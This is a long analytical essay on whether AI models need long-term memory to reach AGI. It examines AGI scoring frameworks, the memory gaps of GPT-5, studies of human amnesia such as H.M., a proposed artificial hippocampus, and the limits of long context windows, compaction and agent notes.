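Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989 and it still affects large models, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim that it only needs engineering. Amodei can reply that longer contexts avoid the problem because they leave the weights unchanged. For updating the weights, he suggests an inner loop, in which an agent learns during a single episode, and an outer loop, in which it learns across many. Dupoux and colleagues also propose an inner and an outer loop, but they think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. So having a rough idea of the solution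 doesn't tell us how hard it will be to build.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that the lack of long-term memory needs a special solution. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe for AI researchers", an irresistible puzzle that distracts them from scaling up their systems. He expects scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

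### Obstacles that went away

Lambert's confidence and much of Amodei's come from the history of the field. Critics once said that language models could handle grammar but not meaning, and later that they couldn't reason. Amodei recalls that in about 2023 reasoning seemed to be a fundamental obstacle. It "turned out just to be RL", he says, meaning reinforcement learning in which the model can write down its working. He thinks there may already be some evidence that continual learning is also "not as difficult as it seems". The research organisation METR has found that the tasks models can finish have grown from those that take skilled humans minutes to those that take them many hours, although no model's weights changed while it worked.

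This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that current methods can't achieve long-term memory, because people have been bad at telling which gaps are fundamental. It is a weaker reason to expect this particular gap to close quickly.

The reasoning gap closed when developers adopted a new training method, which worked best where a computer could check the answers, as in mathematics and code. Amodei allows for such a change when he says that scale plus a slightly different way of thinking will solve continual learning. But nobody has a set of correct answers for checking whether an editor has learned a show's taste. Grammar and reasoning are also much the same for every user, so a developer can improve them once, for everyone, with more data, whereas no amount of internet text will include what the bakery's owner said to her bank manager.

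The growth in task length is ambiguous too. Each model's weights stayed fixed while it was in use, but developers trained new models between measurements, so the trend supports frequent retraining at least as much as it supports doing without memory. Test tasks also have to come with a complete brief, because every model starts them with no background on the work, so they don't measure how much a year in the job would have helped.

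Patel reads the same history differently. He reminded Amodei that three years earlier, Amodei had predicted that an hour's conversation with an AI would soon be hard to tell from one with a well-educated person. Amodei was right, but Patel had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it didn't. People then said that what AI lacked was continual learning, and Patel expects them to find something else lacking after that. Amodei answered that continual learning might not be a barrier at all, though he granted that some barriers are real, such as the need for data. He guessed there was about an even chance that an AI would match an editor who had worked for Patel for six months within one to three years, and he was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten.

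## How much of the distance to AGI is memory?

Patel and Amodei disagree about how much memory matters, but neither puts a number on it. Hendrycks and colleagues did in October 2025, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57 points out of 100, where 100 means AGI. Long-term memory storage accounts for 10 of the 43 missing points. That share depends heavily on choices unrelated to the model, such as how to combine the scores.

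### Ten abilities, ten points each

The framework takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which almost all major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for correlated scores. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, psychologists treat those tests as measures of one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues make each of ten broad abilities worth 10 points.

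| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Missing from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
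| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

To get any points for storage, a system must recall something in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Most of the tests come after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. Four of the ten points are for associations, such as putting names to faces, signing emails to a user's partner differently from formal ones, or applying a cipher when given only its name. Three are for remembering the gist of a 3,000-word story, a film and past conversations. The last three are for exact recall of items such as a phone number, a limerick, a list of up to 20 words or a circuit diagram. GPT-5 got none of the ten points. Most adults probably wouldn't get all ten, since the word list requires 90% accuracy two days later.

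By this measure, storage is the largest single gap between GPT-5 and AGI, but it accounts for only 23% of the missing points. GPT-5 would score 67 if its storage were perfect and nothing else changed, and 90 if it had perfect scores on everything except storage.

The size of the memory gap depends on which losses are counted together, though. GPT-5 also lost six points on retrieval, which covers how fluently and accurately a model recalls what it has learned, and four of those were for making things up. Including all six brings the long-term memory gap to 16 points. But GPT-5 lost another 16 on images and sound: six on vision, four on hearing and six on working memory, where it lost points only on tests that involved pictures or audio. The two gaps overlap, because about four of the ten storage points are for remembering things like faces, voices, films and diagrams. A system that remembered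 text perfectly but couldn't make sense of images or sound would earn only about six of the ten.

The equal weights are also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an older list of 16 broad abilities that counts long-term storage and retrieval as one. Hendrycks and colleagues split them, as newer versions of the theory do. If they had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61, and storage would account for a seventh of the shortfall. The older list also includes touch, smell and several kinds of physical coordination. Adding one physical ability to Hendrycks and colleagues' ten, with a score of zero, would lower GPT-5's score to 52 and storage's share to 19%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another scoring scheme based on the theory, includes a sensory and motor domain.

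Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. It's also unclear whether abilities that go together in people go together in models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that one common factor explained 92% of the variation among models on a set of four benchmarks in 2023–2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. If the pattern can change that much with one new training method, a list drawn from human test scores is an unreliable guide to what an AI needs.

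### What a single zero does to the score

The total is a simple average, so a system can score high while lacking one of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead changes how the scores are averaged. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is 30%. The harmonic mean, which averages their reciprocals and inverts the result, is 18%. With ten abilities, the geometric mean is the tenth root of the product, so a single zero makes it zero. By that measure, GPT-5 and any other system without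 memory storage score 0% on progress towards AGI, however good they are at everything else.

Fourati's measure covers the whole range between these rules. For *n* abilities with scores *s*ᵢ, written as fractions of the full mark,

AGIₚ = [ (1/*n*) Σᵢ max(*s*ᵢ, *ε*)ᵖ ]^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average and *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, while *p* = 0 stands for the geometric mean. The lower *p* is, the more a weak ability drags down the result. The floor *ε* is one millionth and replaces any zero, which would otherwise wipe out the score for every *p* from 0 down. The coherence score is the average over the range:

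AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGIₚ d*p*.

Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58 points. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than zero because of the floor. Its mean is close to zero when *p* is −0.5 or lower. Averaged over the whole range of *p*, its score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

Memory matters far more on this measure. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 with a storage score of 30% and no other improvement. Its ordinary average rises by only three points, to 61%, but its coherence score rises from 24% to about 55%. A system with perfect scores on the other nine abilities and no storage would have an ordinary average of 90% but a coherence score of only about 38%. GPT-5 with a poor memory would therefore score well above a system that is perfect at everything except memory, and that ranking is hard to believe for most paid work.

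The floor also has a large effect. If Fourati had set it at one hundredth, GPT-5 would score about 36% instead of 24%, although no user could tell a memory one-millionth as good as a person's from one that is a hundredth as good. Fourati defends the measure partly by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But those puzzles don't require a system to remember anything from an earlier session, so the match may well be a coincidence.

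The right way to combine the scores depends on how tasks use the abilities. The bookkeeper's reports needed both memory and reasoning, so multiplying the two scores made sense. Translating a contract needs no memory of last week, so a geometric mean underrates a system that does such work. An ordinary average overrates a system that has to look after the same client for a year.

### Do saved notes count as memory?

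ChatGPT already had a memory feature in 2025, so its users could have objected to the zero. Whether such a feature counts is another choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory of human intelligence doesn't fix the conditions for testing an AI's memory. About six of the ten storage points test recall of information that saved notes could probably hold, such as a phone number, an email sign-off or the steps of a cipher. GPT-5 would score about 63 if its notes were perfect.

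Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide the gap. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and, in their view, won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Searching documents can find facts, but the researchers don't consider it a substitute for a memory that keeps updating with experience. Relying on search also hides a separate problem, that models can't reliably recall what they learned in training. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

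These are reasons to expect notes to work badly, but evaluators could test that by allowing notes and scoring the results. Ruling notes out in advance nearly guarantees the zero. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* makes this objection and asks why chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, isn't a workaround too. Chain of thought uses the model's skill at writing to make up for weak logic, yet the testers let GPT-5 use it. The post compares the rule to judging a fictional species by testing one member alone, when its members are only as clever as wolves on their own but become intelligent people in packs of four or five. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that people take memory tests without their diaries, which is fair if the aim is to measure a mind.

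In September 2026 the developer Manton Reece (2026) called language models' memory "almost indistinguishable from learning", citing the seven megabytes of notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had saved for him in small text files.

But the storage tests mostly check recall, not learning. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the framework, acknowledges that a system with a good memory store might do well on them without being a continual learner. Such a system could earn most of the ten points by repeating what someone told it two days earlier. The test closest to on-the-job learning is worth one point and requires remembering a named procedure, such as how to clean a certain type of dataset. No test checks whether the bookkeeper's software would do better with its forty-first client after working for forty others. The framework may therefore exaggerate the gap in storage, which notes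 can partly fill, and largely miss the gap in learning that Patel worries about.

### Ordinary engineering or a breakthrough

A ten-point gap is not necessarily harder to close than a six-point one. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the framework, and Laura Hiscott sort advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" like the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts like the pretrained Transformer, the basis of today's language models. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough.

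Khoja and Hiscott can point to progress on most of the other gaps, but they have no such trend for memory storage. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, scores rose from 43.8% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5 in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often, so the problem looks manageable. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that hearing lags mainly because the big companies haven't made it a priority, since the startup Sesame AI has built much better voice models.

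Khoja and Hiscott are less consistent about video. The best models barely beat chance on IntPhys 2, which tests whether they can tell if the events in a clip are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott still wouldn't be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large improvements, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. They aren't as optimistic about storage, perhaps because companies deploy models with fixed weights, whereas nothing in a model's design stops it from getting better at video.

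Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with no storage can't score more than 90%, so developers would have to solve at least half of the storage problem to reach that score. *Continual Learning* argues that no such forecast is possible, because there has been no progress on storage from which to extend a trend. The framework's own scores are partial evidence against this argument. GPT-4 also scored zero on reasoning, vision and hearing, and less than three years later GPT-5 scored seven, four and six. Scores can therefore rise quickly from zero, but GPT-5 still scored zero on storage.

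### Since GPT-5

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a full scoring of a later model. At least one of GPT-5's gaps has clearly narrowed. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues relate that ability to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version in September 2026, and 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

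The model was the same in both runs, so keeping more of its earlier thinking apparently added 37 points on a test meant to measure reasoning. This was memory within a game, not between sessions. Even so, the result casts doubt on the calculation that GPT-5 would score 67 with perfect storage, because that calculation leaves the other nine scores unchanged when memory improves.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. Under this framework, Astra couldn't be AGI unless it had gained long-term storage. If newer models have recovered half of the 33 points that GPT-5 lost outside storage but still score zero for storage, storage's share of the remaining distance has risen from 23% to 38%. If the tests allowed notes, and the notes earned six points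 for storage, that share would be about 20%.

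## What do people with amnesia show about memory and intelligence?

People who disagree about memory in AI often compare a model without long-term memory to a person with amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* both do this, and Amodei's imaginary biologists, who can't absorb anything new, have much the same condition. Psychologists have studied real people with amnesia since the 1950s.

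### Henry Molaison

*The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes Henry Molaison, known as H.M. until his death in 2008, as probably the best-known patient in the history of neuroscience. By his late twenties, his epilepsy was so severe that he couldn't work. On 1 September 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, reaching eight centimetres back from their tips. The operation probably destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, which helps form new memories, on each side of his brain.

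H.M.'s seizures became less disabling, but he could no longer remember what happened to him. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes an examination in April 1955. H.M. gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, though he was 29. He had been talking to a doctor just before entering the room but denied that anyone had spoken to him. Once he turned to a new task, he couldn't recall the previous one.

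His IQ was now 112, up from 104 in the month before the operation, though the gain might just reflect milder seizures. A long series of tests found no problems with perception, abstract thinking or reasoning, and his arithmetic had improved strikingly. But he scored only 67 on a memory scale. His IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, so decades of amnesia didn't noticeably lower it relative to other people his age.

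Other patients also had severe memory loss but intact intelligence. Scoville and Milner describe a doctor with an IQ of 122 who thought he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been there for six weeks. He drew a dog and an elephant for the examiner and half an hour later didn't recognise the drawings as his own. The surgeon spared another patient's hippocampus, and her memory score of 125 was close to her IQ of 122.

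H.M. had great trouble learning facts as well as remembering events. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers needed 7.3 trials on average. H.M. had learned none of the words when the researchers stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. He did later learn a little about people who became famous after his operation, but he might know that someone was famous without knowing whether that person was a man or a woman.

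But he could still improve with practice. The psychologist Brenda Milner, Scoville's co-author, had him trace the outline of a star while watching only its reflection in a mirror, which everyone finds hard at first. He made fewer errors over three days, although each day he didn't remember doing the task before. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes a study in which nine patients with a different memory disorder fully learned to keep a stylus on a moving target.

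*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) argues that H.M. didn't acquire a skill in the ordinary sense. His hand became more precise, but a skilled person also knows what to do and how to begin, and H.M. had to learn that again each day. The distinction matters for jobs too, because the bookkeeper's experience includes both a practised ability to spot odd figures and knowledge of what to do when she finds one.

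### Growing up with amnesia

H.M.'s memory system worked for 27 years before his operation, so his reasoning might have needed event memory to develop, even if he could reason without it afterwards. People whose hippocampus was damaged in childhood provide a better test of this.

In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three people with amnesia from early brain injuries. According to Duff and colleagues, the injuries occurred at birth, age four and age nine, and left each patient with a hippocampus 43–61% of the normal size. By their teens and early twenties, all three had severe trouble remembering events, both in tests and in daily life. Yet they had learned to speak normally, scored in the low-average to average range on tests of language and factual knowledge, and attended mainstream schools.

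*Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) later reported the same pattern in a larger group of 18 patients. They had an average IQ of 95 and an average memory score of 61, compared with 108 for matched controls. Their reading, writing and number skills were in the normal range. But children with this condition lose their belongings, fail to deliver messages, get lost in new places and forget what a lesson covered.

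One patient, Jon, often takes the underground to the researchers' laboratory. One day the station lift was broken, and he climbed 171 steps to the street. When he arrived, he told the researchers he had taken the lift as usual. They asked how he knew, and he replied, "I always take the lift!" He knew that he usually took the lift but didn't remember climbing the steps, so he inferred that he had taken the lift that day too.

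These patients seem to learn mostly through repetition. After watching old newsreel footage once, Jon recalled much less than the controls did. Duff and colleagues report that people with his condition do far better, and sometimes as well as other people, if they see material several times and only have to recognise it. Duff and colleagues therefore dispute the idea that factual learning survives intact. Vocabulary tests measure what someone has learned over a lifetime, so they may not show how slowly the person learned it. More demanding tests also show gaps in old knowledge. For common things such as a shirt, adults with amnesia listed only about half as many features as other people did.

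Another experiment suggests that arbitrary facts are the hardest for these patients to learn. Adults with amnesia described abstract figures to a partner and made up names for them, such as "siesta man" for one that looked like a person lying against a tree. They settled on these names as quickly as healthy people did and still used them six months later. When the partner chose the names, the patients learned little, probably because the names seemed arbitrary to them. The bakery's preference for reports without charts is also arbitrary, since nobody could work it out from general knowledge of bakeries.

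### What an intelligence test misses

An IQ test could hardly have revealed H.M.'s memory loss. The examiner explains each task, the questions are short, and most adults learned the vocabulary and arithmetic years earlier. H.M. could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to AAAS's *The Nature of Amnesia*. Forgetting each question when he moved on to the next would have lowered his score very little.

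The psychologist Donald Hebb faced a similar problem in the late 1930s. According to *Hebb and Cattell*, he tested four people after surgeons had removed their left frontal lobes and found no sign that their IQs had fallen, though only one had taken the test beforehand. Hebb called for new tests that measured different abilities separately, rather than concluding that the frontal lobes were useless.

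The choice of patients can also make memory and intelligence look more independent than they are. *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition* explains that clinicians commonly define amnesia as a severe memory disorder in someone whose general intelligence is largely preserved, so people who lose both may get a different diagnosis. This objection applies less to H.M., because psychologists tested him before and after his operation. The scores of children injured at birth are more informative in another way, because these children learned everything they know after the injury.

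The loss is much more apparent in daily life. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student whose illness damaged his hippocampus on both sides. His verbal IQ was 116 and his language and executive functions (planning and self-control) tested as normal, but he had to abandon his doctorate. Young people with early amnesia can't become as independent as others their age and rely heavily on relatives and teachers, according to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*.

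A person with partial memory loss may still be able to hold a job. One of Scoville and Milner's patients had a milder memory defect and earned her living as a domestic worker. After two days at a new house she could give its address and describe the furniture, but she hadn't learned her employer's name.

So people who can't form new memories of events can still reason well on tests, but they have great difficulty living independently and carrying out long projects. This is a problem for Amodei's example, because the PhD student was clever enough for research and still couldn't finish it. Amodei's biologists might do better if they had something the student lacked, such as the ability to take in all their notes at once.

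### How a model differs from a patient

In one respect, a model with fixed weights is worse off than H.M., because it gains nothing lasting from repetition unless its developer trains it again. H.M.'s tracing improved from day to day, whereas the model writes its hundredth report with the same weights as its first. H.M. also learned the layout of his home, apparently by walking around it every day. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that he drew an accurate floor plan in 1966 and another 11 years later, after he had moved out. Jon keeps up with the news by watching and reading it.

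In other respects, a model has a large advantage over people with amnesia. H.M. lost track of a task as soon as he turned to the next one, while a model can keep a whole book in its context window. The PhD student could have kept a notebook, but he would have read it far more slowly than a model and then forgotten much of it. A patient also has to remember that the notebook exists, whereas a harness can load a model's notes automatically.

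H.M.'s difficulties are therefore a poor guide to which jobs will be hard for a model. A model with good notes should handle recent facts, such as a client's new address, better than he did. It might do worse than he did at tasks that people learn by repeating them until they no longer need instructions.

### The case for an artificial hippocampus

Park (2026), in *Position*, makes the most ambitious argument from this research to AI, which is that AGI will need an artificial version of explicit memory. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which covers facts and events that people can consciously recall, from implicit memory, which includes habits and motor skills. Park thinks language models have only implicit learning, because training changes them gradually by correcting errors and they then respond automatically. The hippocampus, by contrast, can store an event after one exposure,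 even when there is no prediction error to correct. Park argues that AGI will need this ability because long-term planning, self-monitoring and logical reasoning depend heavily on explicit memory.

The proposed module would receive an experience as a list of numbers, *E*, and turn it into a sparse code, *S*, in which most entries are zero. A matrix *A* would record which entries had been active together, and a table *P* would link each entry to the content it stands for. Later, part of the experience would be enough to recover the rest:

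*S*_retrieved = σ(*A* *S*_partial), *Y* = *P*ᵀ *S*_retrieved.

Here σ keeps only the most strongly activated entries, and *Y* should be close to the original *E*. For example, if the bookkeeper mentioned the bakery's report, the module might retrieve the two-page limit and the story of the bank manager who misread a chart, although each had come up only once. The module would also have to keep similar experiences separate and weaken old links to make room for new ones. Park sets out eight such requirements but reports no working system, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone will meet them all at once.

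Park cites H.M., who lost much of his hippocampus, as evidence that losing explicit memory causes other abilities to fail, including reasoning, goal-directed behaviour and imagining the future. The claim about imagination has some support, since Duff and colleagues note that people with amnesia give fewer details when they describe past or imagined events. But H.M. is poor evidence for the claim about reasoning, because after the loss his reasoning tested as normal and his arithmetic improved.

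Park could reply that reasoning uses semantic memory, the part of explicit memory that holds facts and concepts, and that H.M. still had the concepts he learned before 1953. The children are harder to explain this way, because they learned to read and work with numbers despite early damage. Park also argues that the 1997 study shows fluent language doesn't need explicit memory, since the patients' semantic memory was intact. But Park counts semantic memory as explicit memory, so the study can't show that. The slow learning that Duff and colleagues emphasise suggests the weaker conclusion that the hippocampus makes concepts much easier to acquire, but people can still acquire many of them when it is badly damaged.

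Jon's mistake about the lift fits Park's account of self-monitoring better. Park attributes models' made-up answers partly to the lack of any record of where their knowledge came from, and Jon had no memory of that morning to check his answer against. Some people with damaged memories are aware of the problem, though. One of Scoville and Milner's patients, whose loss was milder, complained of forgetting ordinary events and found it very embarrassing. A memory of events during use also wouldn't show where a model had picked up a false claim in training.

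Park's examples of failures in ChatGPT-5 are less convincing. The model added up 108 ones and got 120, failed to swap the letters *a* and *e* consistently, and gave a wrong solution to a Sudoku puzzle. None of these tasks requires memory of an earlier session. They are also single examples from a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Park says that success on such problems wouldn't prove that a model had explicit memory, because developers might have trained it on similar ones. That is a reasonable worry, but it means that failures count as support for the theory while later successes can't count against it.

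The paper suggests a fairer test. Researchers could train a model without any multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it could multiply. Success would be strong evidence of explicit memory by Park's standard, but weaker evidence of long-term memory, since the model might work out the answers within one session.

The patients' cases support Park's argument more strongly when it comes to long projects. Park accepts that models already plan well within the context window, but argues that they need event memory to write a 1,000-page book or complete a year-long project. The PhD student's case shows how badly a capable person can do without event memory. We can't tell from his case whether a model would need something like a hippocampus or could manage with written records, because he couldn't reread a year of records before each day's work,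 as a model might.

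## How far can long contexts and notes replace memory?

A model without long-term memory can make up for it by rereading its records only if they fit in its context window or something picks out the right parts. Suppose an agent keeps the books of a food wholesaler, and its emails, invoices and tool results come to 50,000 words a day. After 125 working days, about half a year, the record is 6.25 million words long. That is about 8.3 million tokens, at the rate of about 1.33 tokens per English word given in *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026).

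The largest windows they list hold about an eighth of that. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol take about a million tokens, while Kimi K2.6 takes 256,000 and Claude Opus 4.5 takes 200,000. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* also gives a million for that model. A million tokens covers only fifteen days of the wholesaler's business.

### The cost of keeping everything in view

Long contexts use up a lot of ordinary computer memory. When a model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key determines which later tokens will draw on this one, and the value is what they draw from it. A later token brings a query, *q*, and the layer gives each earlier token *i* the weight

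*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*),

where *k*ᵢ is that token's key and *d* is the length of a key. The layer then adds up the values in proportion to their weights. To avoid computing the keys and values again for every new token, the chips store them, and the store grows as the text does.

A large model might have 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values), where each key or value is a list of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number. One token then needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, so the wholesaler's 8.3 million tokens need about 2.7 TB. Belcak and colleagues ran some smaller models on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop machine with about 109 GB available for a model. This one agent's record would need 25 of those machines, not counting the space for the model itself.

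Developers have found ways to shrink the store. Belcak and colleagues ran Kimi K2.6 with one byte per stored number instead of two. In Step 3.7 Flash, three layers in four look back only 512 tokens. In Qwen 3 Coder Next, three in four keep a running state that stays the same size however long the text gets. If the example model used either method in three quarters of its layers and stored each number in one byte, its store would shrink to about 0.34 TB, an eighth of the original but still more than three desktop machines can hold. The changed layers also can't retain everything, so the model relies on the remaining quarter for exact details from much earlier in the text.

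The model also has to go through the stored keys and values each time it produces a token. On rented chips, Belcak and colleagues found that serving a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each new token 3.6 times as expensive for GLM 5.2 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Customers rarely notice this because companies usually charge a flat price per token, but they do pay for rereading. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reseller's page, lists $10 per million input tokens, or $1 if the provider still has the processed text in its cache. Even at the lower price, an agent that rereads a full million-token window at each of 200 steps would cost about $200 for the reading alone. A law firm might pay that for a big case, but the bakery wouldn't for a two-page report.

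### Shortening the history

Because of these costs, harnesses often shorten the history. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is looking for a missing payment. It opens an invoice, searches the bank statement and writes to the customer, and the harness adds each action and its result to the context. When the context reaches a set length, the harness has the model write a summary, then starts a new context containing only the task and the summary. The agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, and the next compaction will summarise this summary along with the newer steps. A cruder harness deletes the oldest messages instead.

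Belcak and colleagues tested how compaction affects performance by making two models compact very often. They limited the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks of long tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software and handling customers' requests. Claude Opus 4.5 scored from 3.7 points lower to 5.6 points higher than it did with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 3.3 points lower to 4.4 points higher. Under most of the limits, neither model lost more than two points.

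The researchers then discarded the context after every action, so the model carried forward only a written description of the current state of the task. H.M. would have had to work like this if he had relied on a notebook. With only these notes, Opus 4.5 fixed 70.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0% with its full history, and Sol fixed 82.4%, compared with 84.4%. So for at least some demanding work, good notes can replace nearly all of a model's memory of what it has just done.

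This is much weaker evidence about work that lasts half a year. On the two benchmarks where Belcak and colleagues discarded the context after each action, the median task took only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens with the full history, so there usually wasn't much to forget. A programming agent's work is also saved in the files it edits, which remain after a compaction. But if an agent gradually works out which customers pay late, and which of them respond to a phone call, that knowledge exists only in its context unless the agent writes it down.

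Belcak and colleagues accept that summaries can't be enough for every task. In their example, an agent tosses coins and may later have to report the result of any one toss, but a summary of fixed length must eventually leave some results out. Their remedy is to save a complete log and let the agent search it. This worked well for long documents. Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher when it searched files than when it took the whole text into its context.

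But an agent searches a log only if something prompts it to. A log would have contained the reason for Patel's optimisation, but when Claude Code undid it, the model would have had no reason to look there.

### Finding one fact and learning from a thousand

Even when the whole record fits in the context window, models tend to use it less well as it gets longer. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost about the same amount of accuracy each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some models' accuracy collapsed, but others lost only another 5 to 15 points by a million tokens. The position of the evidence matters too. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made least use of evidence near the middle of the text, even in contexts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

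The decline depends a lot on the task. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) compares the recall of facts with two harder uses of a long text. The first is tracking a state, such as where a ball is after hundreds of swaps between cups. The second is learning a pattern, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of his games, or ranking papers as a conference chair with particular tastes would.

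At 512,000 tokens, the strongest commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had close to perfect recall, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. When Yen and colleagues compared models at different input lengths, some scores on the harder tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

The state-tracking results probably make models look worse than they'd be in practice, because Yen and colleagues told them not to solve these tasks with code. A real agent could follow the cups with a few lines of Python. The results on patterns are more worrying. Some models improved at first, but most then got worse as they got more examples, which should have made the patterns easier to learn. Some of these tasks, such as predicting share prices, are hard for anyone, but that doesn't explain why a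 model would do worse with more data.

This weakens the argument that models learn well from what is in the context window, at least when they have to infer the answer from thousands of cases, as the bookkeeper did. Performance also depends on the difficulty of the question, as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on texts of about 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the simplest questions, but all did far worse as the questions got harder.

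### From conversation to note and back

External memory avoids long contexts. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) describes ChatGPT's memory feature as combining a record of the user's preferences with searches of earlier chats. Developers can add memory to their own agents with products such as Mem0 and LangMem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills. Earlier models relied on compaction, which repeatedly summarizes the context, and OpenAI presumably built the new method because compaction didn't work perfectly.

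A fact can be lost at several points between the conversation and the answer, starting with the model failing to save it. *DyadMem* (2026), which tests how well agents remember their work with users, found that open-weight models saved only about 15% of what they should have. Most of the models tested can evidently use a good memory but aren't good at keeping one. Models answered 79–96% of the questions correctly when they were given the right memories. When they had to build and search their own notes, open-weight models averaged 48% and proprietary models 57%.

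Notes can also lose the conditions that made them true. *Useful memories become faulty* describes agents that keep rewriting their lessons from earlier tasks. One lesson was correct for tasks where the agent picked up an object and put it somewhere. The lesson lost its conditions as the agent rewrote it, and it then misled the agent on a task that also required cleaning the object. The bakery's note would go wrong in the same way if "no charts in reports for the bank" were shortened to "no charts".

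An agent may also ignore a note in its context. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) counted 55 trials in which the harness had retrieved the correct, current value and put it into the context, but the agent acted on that value in only 30. The rate at which a product finds the right memory will therefore overstate how useful the product is.

These losses add up over months. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated ten users for up to three months, or about 2,000 sessions each. They scored each answer as

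max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *F*)),

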